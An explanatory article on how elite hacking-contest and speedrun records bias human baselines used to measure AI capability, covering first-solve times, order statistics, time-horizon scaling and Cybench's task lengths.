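# Elite competition records as human baselines for AI: what biases them and how much it matters

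## What a human baseline is and what competition records measure

Researchers often report an AI system's results relative to people, for example that a model matches an expert or completes tasks that take a professional an hour. The human baseline is the measured or estimated human performance in such a comparison. Some researchers recruit people and time them. Others take the baseline from competitions held for other purposes, such as hacking contests, programming contests, or public races to make a piece of software run faster. Competition records are plentiful and often precise, but they describe the people who entered, and mostly those who won.

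A hacking contest from March 2025 shows how much an AI's ranking depends on which people it is compared with. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box set 20 challenges and let AI agents compete with human teams for 48 hours. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that the best agent solved 19 of the 20 and came 20th. It clearly lost to the winning team, but it placed in the top 5% of all 403 registered teams and in the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. The other 245 teams solved nothing, so an agent with a single correct answer would have beaten the median registered team. The leaderboard doesn't show how the agent compares with a working security professional, because entrants ranged from casual players to professional competitors and are not listed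 separately.

A baseline's reference population is the group of people whose performance it represents. Researchers choose different populations for different purposes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, to compare AI with the full range of human ability. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills that bear on biosecurity, used biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience, gave them at most five hours per task and paid them $200 for each task they finished. Both choices seem reasonable, and in both cases the people running the test decided whom they wanted and checked whom they got.

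[Correction to the last sentence, which came out garbled. It should read: "Both choices are defensible, and in both cases the people running the test decided whom they wanted and checked whom they got."]

The entrants behind a contest record chose themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to disclose any feature of recruitment likely to bias the sample. It also asks them to justify a human summary figure that is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model. Under this standard, a developer who used a winning time as the baseline would have to disclose that the entrants were self-selected and justify reporting the best result.

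### How a hacking contest produces a record

A capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, is a hacking competition in which teams score points by solving challenges that each reveal a secret string, called the flag. The challenges fall into categories such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. A team downloads files or starts its own copy of a vulnerable server, finds the flaw, exploits it, and submits the flag to the contest website, which checks the string and records the submission time.

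*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024), a benchmark built from past challenges, describes a typical challenge. A website requires a username, a password and three one-time codes. The files that come with the challenge reveal the username and password, and a bug in how the program compares values lets an attacker get past the codes without knowing them.

The first solve time is the time from a challenge's release to the first correct submission by any team, which players call first blood. The end of that interval is easy to identify. On rCTF, a platform for running contests, it is the time of the earliest accepted flag. The start takes more care because release schedules differ. Some contests release every challenge at the start of the event, so one start time applies to all of them. SekaiCTF released its challenges in waves, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted each challenge's own release time.

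Either way, the clock runs even when nobody is working on the challenge. If every team spends five hours on easier problems before turning to a hard one, the hard one's first solve time includes those five hours. Petrov and Volkov explain that Hack The Box, for its own difficulty estimates, starts the clock when a participant first opens the files or the server, and takes the median. That median could be shorter than the first solve time if everyone left the challenge until late.

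Contests also differ in how they reward speed. Hack The Box's *What is a CTF?* says that a first blood, the first solve of a challenge, often earns extra points, though the company's current scoring gives none. rCTF's *Things we will not implement* rules out such a bonus because it would reward "time zone, team size, and availability at the opening minute" along with skill. These factors affect first solve times whether or not there is a bonus.

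A leaderboard ranks teams by total points. On Hack The Box, a challenge is worth fewer points as more participants solve it, so a team's score depends partly on what its rivals solve. Ties go to the faster team. CTFd, another contest platform, favours whoever solved earlier, and rCTF recommends ranking tied teams by the time of the last solve that brought each to its final score.

Tie-breaks can change a ranking considerably. Four agents in the Palisade contest solved 19 challenges each, but they came 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd. Anthropic, whose model Claude came 30th, reports that the researcher in charge started it 32 minutes late. If it had started on time, Claude would have come 22nd with the same hacking ability.

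### What a speedrun record is

A speedrun is a public contest to reach a fixed goal in the least time. The most important one for AI research is the NanoGPT speedrun, whose contributors rewrite a training program to get a small language model to a set level of accuracy sooner.

The time on such a record is the computer's running time, so anyone who wants a human baseline has to estimate separately how long people worked on the improvement. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, also points out that the history contains only ideas that worked. It omits failed attempts, which also took people time.

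METR (2026) later proposed comparing AI agents and people by what they achieve for the same money. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and people would make equal improvements on a problem. The agent would achieve more than people below that budget and less above it.

### Why evaluators reuse these records

Paying people to produce baselines is expensive. In a review of its own method, METR (2026) calls both building tasks and timing people on them "super expensive". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) assumes a rate of $143.61 an hour for a professional engineer. At that rate, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs about $5,700, and an evaluator needs several attempts, some of which will fail.

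Long tasks are therefore scarce in test suites. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that its longer estimates rely on only six tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Contests provide human times in that range for free. For example, the slowest first solve in Cybench took 24 hours and 54 minutes. Speedruns cover even longer efforts, since people may work on one problem for months or years.

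The records are also public and fairly hard to fake. A flag is either right or wrong, and the platform logs when it arrived. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, values the NanoGPT speedrun because every record comes with its model design, training curves and running time. Both kinds of record can still be gamed. Gundlach says the speedrun suffers from benchmark hacking, and rCTF logs internet addresses so that organisers can investigate when several teams submit the same flag from one place.

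Another reason Anthropic gives for entering live contests is that the challenges are new, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. Once a contest ends and players publish their solutions, later models may have trained on them. An evaluator who reuses an old first solve time still has a human baseline, but can't be sure the challenge is new to the model.

### From human times to a time horizon

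Human completion times influence claims about AI most through the 50% time horizon. This is how long humans take to complete tasks on which an AI system has an estimated 50% chance of success, based on a statistical model. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the system can do, not the time the system spends on them, which is usually much shorter.

The calculation starts by giving each task a human time, t. METR mostly uses the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. This success filter leaves out the failures, which can make a task look shorter than it is. A study that relies on contest records may instead use the first solve time as t.

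The AI system then attempts every task, and the evaluator records its successes and failures. Finally, the evaluator fits this curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log h − log t)))

The fitted parameters are the slope, a, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon, h. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h can be read off the curve. With a = 1, natural logarithms and a horizon of 60 minutes, the curve predicts 80% success on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task.

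Suppose every human time t is a quarter of what a working professional would need. The formula depends on t only through log h − log t, which equals log(h/t). Dividing the horizon h and every t by four leaves that ratio unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the quality of the fit stay the same. A four-hour horizon becomes a one-hour horizon. In general, multiplying every t by a constant c multiplies h by c.

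Every model's horizon h changes by the same factor c, so on a chart of log h against release date, all the points move by log c and the slope of the trend stays the same. The doubling time therefore does not change, but the date at which the trend reaches a given level does. Kwa and colleagues calculate that, for a horizon of one working month, halving all horizons delays that date by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

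Two studies of offensive cybersecurity loosely fit this pattern. Peters (2025) found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, with a doubling time of about five months. He based his human times for contest tasks mainly on first-blood times. When a reader objected that these are the fastest times in a group, he agreed that they could help explain his low horizons. A later study by Lyptus Research involved ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it put the horizon of early-2026 models at about three hours, with a recent doubling time of 5.7 months. The two studies' horizons differ thirtyfold, but their doubling times are similar. Newer models explain some of the gap in horizons, perhaps a factor of three at that pace. The tasks and the AI systems' working budgets also differed,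 so the rest of the gap doesn't cleanly measure the bias in first-blood times.

The scaling result holds only if the error is the same for short and long tasks. Suppose a tenfold increase in a task's true length produces only a 6.3-fold increase in recorded time, perhaps because harder challenges attract more teammates. Recorded time then grows as the 0.8 power of true time, and a true doubling time of seven months appears to be 8.75 months. METR argues in its review that such errors would matter little for its own long-run trend, because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. The review also cites a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who worries that most of the longest tasks have no measured baseline, so a systematic error in those tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

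### Four questions to ask of a record

- Who took part? At a Hack The Box contest in November 2025, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. At the other end of the scale, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes harder challenges that novices and technical users found very difficult even with eight hours and a chatbot. For many of them there may be no completion time to record.

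- How many tried? The fastest of 4,000 teams will usually beat the fastest of 40, even if both crowds are equally skilled. A fastest time is an order statistic, a value defined by its rank in a sample, and it depends on the size of the sample. The contests behind Cybench drew anywhere from about 500 teams to 4,493. The same issue arises when an evaluator scores an AI system by its best of k attempts.

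- How many people worked together? A first solve time is wall-clock time, the elapsed time on the clock. Person-hours are the summed working time of everyone involved. If four people spend an hour on a challenge, the record shows one hour and an employer would pay for four. Team sizes are often unknown: rCTF gives each team one shared token, so the platform cannot count its members.

- How well did they know the task? Prior practice with a type of task, its tools or the particular code changes human performance, and this change is the familiarity effect. The human teams that kept pace with the AI agents in the Palisade contest credited long experience as competitive players and knowledge of the standard techniques. In ordinary software work the effect can be very large. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a codebase's own maintainers to fix the same issues.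 With a doubling time of seven months, that is the equivalent of 16 to 29 months of AI progress.

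## The statistics of the fastest finisher

A first solve time depends on how many people tried and how much their times differ. A short calculation shows the size of each effect.

Suppose n people attempt the same task independently, and let F(t) be the probability that any one of them finishes within time t. Each person is still working at time t with probability 1 − F(t). The fastest time exceeds t only if all n people are still working, which has probability (1 − F(t))^n. So the probability that somebody has finished is

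P(fastest time ≤ t) = 1 − (1 − F(t))^n

The lecture notes *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) use the same argument for the largest of n values, which is below x only if every value is. *Evolution of Athletic Records* (Gembris, Taylor and Suter, 2007) gives the matching formula for the average of the smallest value.

The median of the fastest time is the value it falls below half the time. Setting the probability to one half gives

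F(t) = 1 − 2^(−1/n)

For large n, the median record among n independent solvers is a time that about 0.69/n of solvers would match or beat. With 100 solvers, that is only 0.7%. The record therefore depends on the extreme fast end of the distribution and hardly at all on the ordinary solver.

### A worked example

Calculating actual times requires choosing a shape for F. A common choice for solving times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. This shape arises when many factors multiply. In the model of *Modelling and Using Response Times in Online Courses* (2018), for instance, a typical response time is the question's characteristic time multiplied by the person's slowness. *Does it matter if you answer slowly?* (2010) cites four earlier studies in which the lognormal fitted times on single test questions better than other common distributions.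 The lognormal is only a reasonable guess here, because test questions are much shorter than hacking challenges.

If a task has a median solving time of four hours and a log standard deviation of 1, using natural logarithms, about two thirds of solvers finish between 1.5 and 11 hours. For 10 solvers, F(t) must equal 0.067, which occurs 1.5 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve. The typical fastest time is therefore four hours multiplied by e^(−1.5), or about 54 minutes. The table gives the same calculation for larger fields and for a log standard deviation of 0.5.

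| Number of solvers | Typical fastest time, log standard deviation 1 | Typical fastest time, log standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54 minutes | 1 hour 53 minutes |
| 100 | 20 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 49 minutes |

With 100 solvers and the larger spread, the record time is about a twelfth of the median time. If every human time used to estimate Peters's six-minute horizon were too short by a factor of about twelve, the corrected horizon would be about 70 minutes.

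In this example, spread affects the record more than the number of solvers does. A thousand solvers with the smaller spread produce a typical record of 49 minutes, barely faster than 10 solvers with the larger spread.

Both spreads are realistic. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of human solving times on five hacking challenges. If the times are lognormal, those figures imply log standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.0. The groups were small, so the individual values are rough. Part of the spread comes from mixing skill levels. On one challenge, beginners averaged three hours and experts averaged 37 minutes.

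Hjort (2026), in *Anyone for chess?*, gives an approximation that separates the effect of spread from the effect of head count. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n people lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. This distance is proportional to the spread but grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of people. The approximation is crude for small fields. For 100 people it gives 3.0 standard deviations, while the exact median is 2.5.

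*Participation Rates and Maximal Performance* uses a simpler rule, in which the expected best result rises by about 0.7 standard deviations each time the group grows by a fixed multiple. This matches the bell curve if the multiple is ten, since going from 100 to 1,000 people raises the expected best result by 0.74 standard deviations.

Hjort also compares two countries whose scores have standard deviations of 15 and 16. He writes that the country with the smaller spread needs a population 15% bigger to produce equally good winners. But by his own formula, the logarithm of its population has to be about 14% bigger, so it would need about 2,600 people to match 1,000 with the wider spread. This correction strengthens his general point that a small difference in spread can outweigh a large difference in numbers.

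Researchers have used both effects to explain the gap between the best male and female chess players. *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (2009) found that the larger number of male players alone predicts 96% of the difference between the 100 best German men and the 100 best German women. Hjort, who analysed players rated above 2100 worldwide, puts more weight on the wider spread of the men's ratings. Either effect could produce a large gap between the best players of two groups whose typical players are equally good.

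Real tasks take some minimum time, but the lognormal lets a large enough crowd push the record as close to zero as you like. Sprinting may be near its minimum. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (2025) estimates that Usain Bolt's record could improve by only about 0.02 seconds, though the estimate has statistical uncertainty. In a hacking contest, somebody has to read the challenge, write the exploit and run it. If 15 minutes of the four-hour task were unavoidable, the typical record for 1,000 solvers would be 24 minutes instead of 10. So the table probably overstates the effect of very large crowds, especially on short tasks.

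### When entrants differ or fail

The calculation assumed that everyone eventually solves the task. If only a share q of entrants can solve it, the formula still works with qF(t) in place of F(t). When 100 teams enter and a tenth of them are capable, the typical first solve takes about 54 minutes, as it would with 10 teams that were all certain to solve the task. The first solve time therefore depends roughly on the number of capable teams, which can be far below the number registered.

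In a small field, failure can reverse the bias. If 10 teams enter and each has a 10% chance of being capable, there is a 35% chance that nobody solves the challenge. If an unsolved challenge counts as infinitely long, the median first solve time is 6.2 hours, longer than a capable team's median of four hours. If the evaluator applies the success filter to whole challenges, keeping only those that somebody solved, the median drops to three hours.

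The assumption that entrants are independent is also doubtful, because they may have learned from the same tutorials or use the same tools, and so get stuck in the same places. Hjort shows that if every pair of entrants has correlation ρ, the distance between the best and the mean is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the typical record for 100 solvers rises from 20 minutes to roughly 40.

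Another kind of correlation occurs when a team that is fast on one challenge is also fast on the others. The formula for any single challenge doesn't change, but the same team keeps setting the records, so its luck and talent don't average out over the benchmark. In the extreme case, each team has one fixed slowness factor for every challenge, and a single team wins them all. With 100 teams and a log standard deviation of 1, the winner's slowness factor would typically vary between contests by about 1.5 times in either direction. Adding more challenges from the same contest wouldn't reduce this variation.

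Often a few teams are much better than everyone else. The probability that nobody has finished by time t is then the product of each team's own 1 − F(t). If five elite teams have a median time of one hour and 95 ordinary teams have a median of four, all with a log standard deviation of 0.5, the typical record is 34 minutes. Removing the ordinary teams would change it by no more than a few seconds, and adding 900 more would lower it by less than a minute. In such a contest the record depends on the few elite teams, and the published head count is almost irrelevant.

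Petrov and Volkov tested how much the choice of elite matters by recalculating the AI time horizon for Cyber Apocalypse, a large public contest, with different percentages of top human teams counted as experts. The estimates kept a similar order of magnitude. This is somewhat reassuring, but estimates of the same order of magnitude can still differ several-fold. They also used Hack The Box's timing method instead of first solves, so their results provide little evidence about the bias in minimum times.

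### When the bias also distorts the trend

In the lognormal model, the ratio of the record to the median time depends on the number of solvers and the spread of their times, not on the task's length. If the number of solvers and the spread are the same for every task, every record understates the median by the same factor, which shifts an AI system's time horizon but not the horizon's doubling time.

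Part of Cybench comes close to this case. For challenges from a Hack The Box contest, Zhang and colleagues used the fastest time on each challenge among the eight teams that had solved everything, so the number of solvers is constant. If the log of solve time has a standard deviation of 1, the fastest of eight teams typically takes a quarter of their median time. These eight teams were very strong, so the fastest time would be an even smaller fraction of the median for ordinary professionals. A team outside the eight may have solved some challenges even sooner.

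Many teams usually try the easy challenges, but few persist with the hard ones. The table compares a task with a one-hour median to one with a 16-hour median. It shows what doubling time an evaluator would measure by using the records as task lengths if the true doubling time were seven months.

| Who solves the tasks | Record on the 1-hour task | Record on the 16-hour task | Ratio of the records | Apparent doubling time |
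|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 solvers on each, log standard deviation 1 | 5 minutes | 82 minutes | 16 | 7.0 months |
| 1,000 solvers on the short task and 10 on the long one, log standard deviation 1 | 2.5 minutes | 3.6 hours | 87 | 4.3 months |
| 100 solvers on each, log standard deviation 0.5 on the short task and 1 on the long one | 18 minutes | 82 minutes | 4.7 | 12.6 months |

AI progress looks faster when hard tasks have fewer solvers, because the gap between short and long tasks then looks wider than it is. It looks slower when solvers' times vary more on hard tasks. These changes are deliberately large, but they show that a bias in human times can affect the trend a lot, in a direction that isn't obvious in advance. The five challenges in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* show no clear relation between task length and the spread of solvers' times, but five small samples couldn't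 settle the question.

An evaluator with the full list of solve times can do better than quoting the fastest. Hjort shows how to estimate a whole distribution from the best k of n values. The method combines the probability of seeing those k values with the probability that the other n − k people did worse. In a contest, it would estimate the median solve time from, say, the 20 fastest solves and the fact that everyone else was slower.

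The method requires n, the number of teams that seriously tried a given challenge, but a contest site may have only the number that registered. The method also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, since it extrapolates from the fastest few to the ordinary solver.

### Why records keep falling

Public speedruns stay open for years, and their best times can only improve. Some improvement would occur even if nobody got better.

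Suppose people make n attempts one after another, each an independent draw from the same distribution. The latest attempt is equally likely to have any rank among the n, so it is the best so far with probability 1/n. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of records, counting the first attempt as one:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

*Record statistics of integrated random walks and the random acceleration process* (2021) points out that the timing of records does not depend on the underlying distribution, provided it is continuous. The expected number of records grows without limit but very slowly. Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* gives 4.76 for 65 attempts, 7.49 for 1,000 and 14.39 for a million.

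He checked the formula against 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver, counting record highs and lows in each month's series, forwards and backwards in time. The average count was 4.77, so a series can produce several records without any effect of training.

In the four-hour example, the typical best time falls from 54 minutes after 10 attempts to 10 minutes after 1,000, even though skill doesn't improve. A chart of the record would appear to show progress that gradually slows, because new records become rarer.

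Gembris and colleagues tested how much of the improvement in athletics this effect could explain. For 22 men's events at the German championships, they used the winning results from 1973 to 1984 to predict the best result of the next 12 years, assuming that ability stayed constant. Only four events fell clearly outside the predicted range, and all four had improved more than predicted. Worldwide results showed more real progress, in 20% to 50% of events. The researchers add that growth in the number of participants speeds up the effect, so a sport with twice as many athletes should see the same chance improvement in half the time.

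The number of records helps to separate luck from improvement. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, reviews a model in which average performance improves by a constant amount with each attempt. The chance of a new record then settles at a fixed level instead of falling towards zero. The model has an exact solution for the Gumbel distribution, where an improvement per attempt of 5% of the distribution's scale gives a long-run chance of about 1 in 20. Under pure luck, the thousandth attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a record.

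Luck alone cannot explain the number of world records in video game speedrunning. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) covers 1,731 records in 25 categories, about 69 per category. If attempts were independent and skill stayed constant, it would take roughly 10^30 attempts to produce 69 records. The dataset includes only categories with at least 50 records, which inflates the average, but even 50 would take more than 10^21 attempts. Players must have improved, whether by practice or by finding better routes through the game.

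In the fitted model, the first new record typically cuts the time by about 12% and the ninth by only about 0.8%. Shrinking improvements are therefore compatible with real progress.

Wergen notes that such tests are difficult to apply to historical sports data because leaderboards usually keep only the best performances, which makes the total number of attempts hard to establish. Without that number, a modest run of records could reflect either improving skill or more people competing.

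### Selection on noise

Solving times vary partly because of luck. A team may try the right idea first, or may have met a similar bug the week before. Picking the best observed result selects for good luck as well as skill, and because of this selection on noise, the best score overstates the team's true ability.

In the earlier example of 100 solvers, the median time was four hours and the record was typically 20 minutes. The winner's log time is about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. If skill and luck each account for half the variance in log times, then on average half of that advantage is skill, and the winner would typically need about 70 minutes on a fresh task of the same difficulty. That is much faster than the median but 3.5 times as long as the record. If luck explained all of the variation, the winner would typically need four hours, like everyone else.

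A baseline set by the record depends on this luck too. *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) describes the same problem in swimming's official points system, which scores each swim against the current world record, "itself a random extreme". An unusually lucky record makes every later swimmer in that event look worse. Similarly, an AI system can look weak on one challenge and strong on the next because of when one human team had its good idea.

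AI scores are also inflated by chance when developers report the best of several results. If 10 agents each have a true success rate of 50% and are each tested once on 40 tasks, with independent results, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. The best of the 10 will score about 62% on average, but would score about 50% if tested again on new tasks. This bias shrinks as the test gets longer and grows with the number of agents or settings the developer tried.

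### Best of k for AI systems

An AI system can make many attempts at a task, and an evaluator may count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k works is

1 − (1 − s)^k

This is the formula for the fastest finisher, with s in place of F(t). A system that succeeds 30% of the time fails 10 times in a row with probability 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, so it succeeds at least once in about 97% of sets of 10 attempts. Some contest systems have run many attempts in parallel to benefit from this.

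The same arithmetic applies to a crowd of people. If each of 100 human teams has a 5% chance of solving a challenge, the chance that at least one team solves it is 99.4%. "Humans solved it" can therefore be true of a challenge that a typical team would very likely fail.

If the 30% is an average over tasks, the 97% is a best case. Bay and Yearick prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that the formula gives an upper bound whenever success rates vary. In an extreme case, the system always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so extra attempts add nothing.

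Their calculation for a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for rates between zero and one, covers the intermediate cases. With an average success rate of 30%, the best-of-10 success rate is 91% if attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.1, and 62% if the correlation is 0.5. Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between attempts once they accounted for each problem's difficulty, so the shortfall comes mainly from the mix of easy and hard problems.

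For this reason *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) defines the usual best-of-k score, pass@k, by applying the formula to each problem separately and then averaging. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that on any one problem with a fixed success rate, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially as k grows. The average of this chance over a benchmark can fall much more slowly, as a power of k, if enough of the problems have success rates close to zero, because those few problems come to dominate the average.

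Best-of-k success is useful only if someone can tell which attempt worked. Bay and Yearick distinguish coverage, which means that at least one attempt succeeds, from selection, which means choosing one answer without knowing which is right. If a system picks its most common answer, more attempts can make it choose a wrong one more consistently. A capture-the-flag contest avoids this problem because the website checks each flag, so a team can run 10 agents and submit whatever they find. A company that asks 10 agents for a security report has no such checker and would have to pay someone to read all 10 reports.

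Scoring an AI by its best of k attempts lengthens its time horizon, while using the first solve time as the human baseline shortens it. If the logistic curve used for time horizons has a slope of 1 and attempts are independent, scoring an agent by its best of 10 runs multiplies its horizon by 14. Using the fastest of 100 people as the human time divides the horizon by 12 if the logarithms of people's solve times have a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator who did both would get close to the correct horizon, but only because the two errors happen to nearly cancel.

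## First-solve times reused as task lengths

When Zhang and colleagues built Cybench in 2024, other hacking benchmarks such as InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench measured a challenge's difficulty by the points the organisers had assigned before anyone tried it. Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on the organisers' opinion, so they used first solve time, which is how long the first team to solve a challenge took. They picked 40 challenges whose times rise fairly evenly on a log scale, from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Half were first solved in under 52 minutes, and only one took longer than eight hours.

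Cybench tested eight models on 40 tasks, giving each model one attempt per task, at most 15 actions and a memory of its last three steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven tasks. Without hints, no model solved any of the 29 tasks with a first solve time above 11 minutes. At least one model solved eight of the other 11. The single-attempt results in the paper's appendix show 31 successes in 88 attempts on these short tasks, or 35%, although its introduction says most attempts succeeded. All eight models failed one challenge that a human team had solved in four minutes. First solve time therefore ranked difficulty fairly well overall, but with a lot of noise among the short tasks.

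The 11-minute ceiling depended partly on the setup. Zhang and colleagues cite a joint test by the US and UK AI safety institutes in which a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowed 100 actions, solved a task with a first-solve time of 75 minutes.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In November 2025 Peters noted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of Cybench at the first attempt. The same rate on the full set would be 33 tasks, and the 33 shortest have first-solve times of up to 2 hours 39 minutes. A month earlier, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) measured 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 35 of the challenges. The models differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the setup. Stronger models have come out since, so Cybench probably has little room left to separate the best ones.

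Researchers still use Cybench. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, tests models on 39 of its challenges. *BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts human completion times from AI results, uses Cybench's first solve times alongside METR's task times. METR's times are meant to represent a person who knows the field but not the particular task, whereas a first solve time represents the fastest team in a contest. A prediction longer than the first solve time may therefore still be right for an ordinary professional.

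### Minima over different crowds

Zhang and colleagues describe first solve time as a measure of difficulty but warn that it depends on who competed in each contest and how the time was calculated. The table combines their list of contests with their account of how they obtained each solve time.

| Contest | Tasks in Cybench | Teams | Source of the first solve time | Range of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
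| Hack The Box, 2024 | 17 | 4,493 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved everything, counted from the start of the contest | 2 minutes to 6 hours 8 minutes |
| SekaiCTF, 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, counted from the challenge's release | 11 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes |
| Glacier, 2023 | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcement, counted from the start of the contest | 5 minutes to 2 hours 39 minutes |
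| HKCert | 2 | More than 500 | Organisers' messages, with some guesswork | 32 and 52 minutes |

The ninefold difference in team numbers makes a much smaller difference to the record time. Suppose every registered team attempts a challenge and can solve it, and solving times are lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1. The typical record among 4,493 teams is then a little over half the record among 500. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is about three quarters.

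How the researchers derived each time can matter more. For one HKCert task, the organisers announced 32 minutes into the contest that ten teams had solved it. The researchers recorded 32 minutes, though the first of those teams must have finished earlier. For the other, the login challenge with one-time codes, the organisers announced four solves after 4 hours 52 minutes. The contest had released a second wave of challenges after four hours and rated this one easy, so the researchers assumed it came from that wave and recorded 52 minutes. If it had been available from the start, the figure would have been more than five times as long. GPT-4o solved this task in a single attempt with step-by-step hints. No model solved a task with a longer first-solve time under those conditions, so the record depends on the researchers' assumption.

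The contests are also unevenly spread over the range of times. Seven of the 11 shortest tasks come from Hack The Box, while five of the six tasks longer than four hours come from SekaiCTF. Any difference in how the two contests produced their times therefore looks like a difference in task length. For the same work, Hack The Box's larger crowd should make its times shorter than SekaiCTF's, but using only eight of its teams and starting every clock when the contest opened should make them longer. We can't tell from the published times which effect is larger, or therefore whether Cybench stretches or compresses the true range of lengths.

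### Errors in opposite directions

Taking the fastest of many teams makes a task look too short, but counting from release can make it look too long.

The Hack The Box times show how large this second error could be. If one person had solved all 17 tasks one after another at the recorded times, they would have worked for 6 hours 8 minutes in total, which is the time of the last solve. But the recorded times add up to 18 hours 31 minutes, because each would include the work on every earlier task. Two challenges in the miscellaneous category have times of 2 hours and 2 hours 3 minutes. The later one could be two hours of work by a second person, or three minutes by someone who had just finished the other.

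Members of real teams split up to work on different tasks, so the overcount is probably smaller than threefold for most of these tasks. It could be larger for the hardest ones, which teams tend to leave until late. The longest task in Cybench has a first-solve time of almost 25 hours, and few people would have worked on it that whole time without sleeping.

Teamwork pushes the other way, because the record gives elapsed time, not the summed hours of everyone on the team.

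### One task in person-hours

Diffecient, a cryptography challenge from SekaiCTF 2022, has a first-solve time of 7 hours 34 minutes. Peters describes a service that stores keys and uses a Bloom filter, a compact list of switched-on bits, to check whether it already has a given key. The filter can wrongly report a match if two different inputs switch on the same bits. The solver has to work out how the service operates, find a published pair of inputs that collide in this way, and submit one so that the service wrongly accepts the other and reveals the flag.

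To convert the record into person-hours, let T be the first solve time, w the time before anyone on the winning team began, and m the average number of people working on the challenge after that. Then

person-hours = m × (T − w)

Only T is known, so the table shows the result for some plausible values of the other two, assuming the team didn't stop after it started.

| Time before anyone started | People working at once, on average | Person-hours |
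|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7.6 |
| None | 3 | 22.7 |
| 4 hours | 1 | 3.6 |
| 4 hours | 3 | 10.7 |
| 6.5 hours | 1 | 1.1 |

All five figures are consistent with the same record, but the highest is about 21 times the lowest. In the fourth row the two errors largely cancel, so reading the record as one person's working time would be wrong by only about 40%.

The hours in the table are still the winning team's. If the fourth row is correct and 20 teams were capable of solving the challenge, the typical capable team would need 6.2 times as long as the fastest, or about 66 person-hours, assuming the log of solve times has a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would need about 27 person-hours.

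This last step probably overcorrects, because it treats the winner's whole lead as faster work. A team can also come first because it opened the challenge first. A lone professional may need fewer person-hours than a team of three, because teammates partly repeat each other's work. However, someone working alone may also lack a necessary skill and never finish. An evaluator could narrow the range a lot by asking the winning team when it started and how many people helped.

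### The six-minute horizon

In July 2025 Peters, a software engineer working in his own time and at his own expense, applied METR's time-horizon method to offensive cybersecurity. He collected 552 tasks from five benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks supplied 362 short terminal commands, which he judged would take an expert between a second and four minutes each. The other three supplied capture-the-flag challenges: 100 beginner tasks from InterCode-CTF, 50 university-level tasks from NYU CTF Bench, and all 40 from Cybench.

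Cybench was the only one of the five with times from real competitions, and he kept the first-solve time for the vast majority of its tasks. He estimated the rest with help from an AI model, using Cybench tasks as reference points for the other two sets of challenges. Any bias in first-solve times could therefore spread to 190 tasks.

He had hoped to collect full lists of submission times from old contest websites so that he could use median solving times instead. Most of the pages had disappeared or were inaccessible, and the researchers behind the benchmarks didn't reply to him.

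Peters's six-minute horizon was about a tenth of the roughly 60 minutes METR had found on software tasks. He suggested that elite teams' first-solve times could explain much of this gap. He also gave reasons hacking might really be harder for AI. An attacker often has to explore for a long time with little feedback, and one wrong step can break a whole attack, while a programmer usually gets error messages and can fix mistakes.

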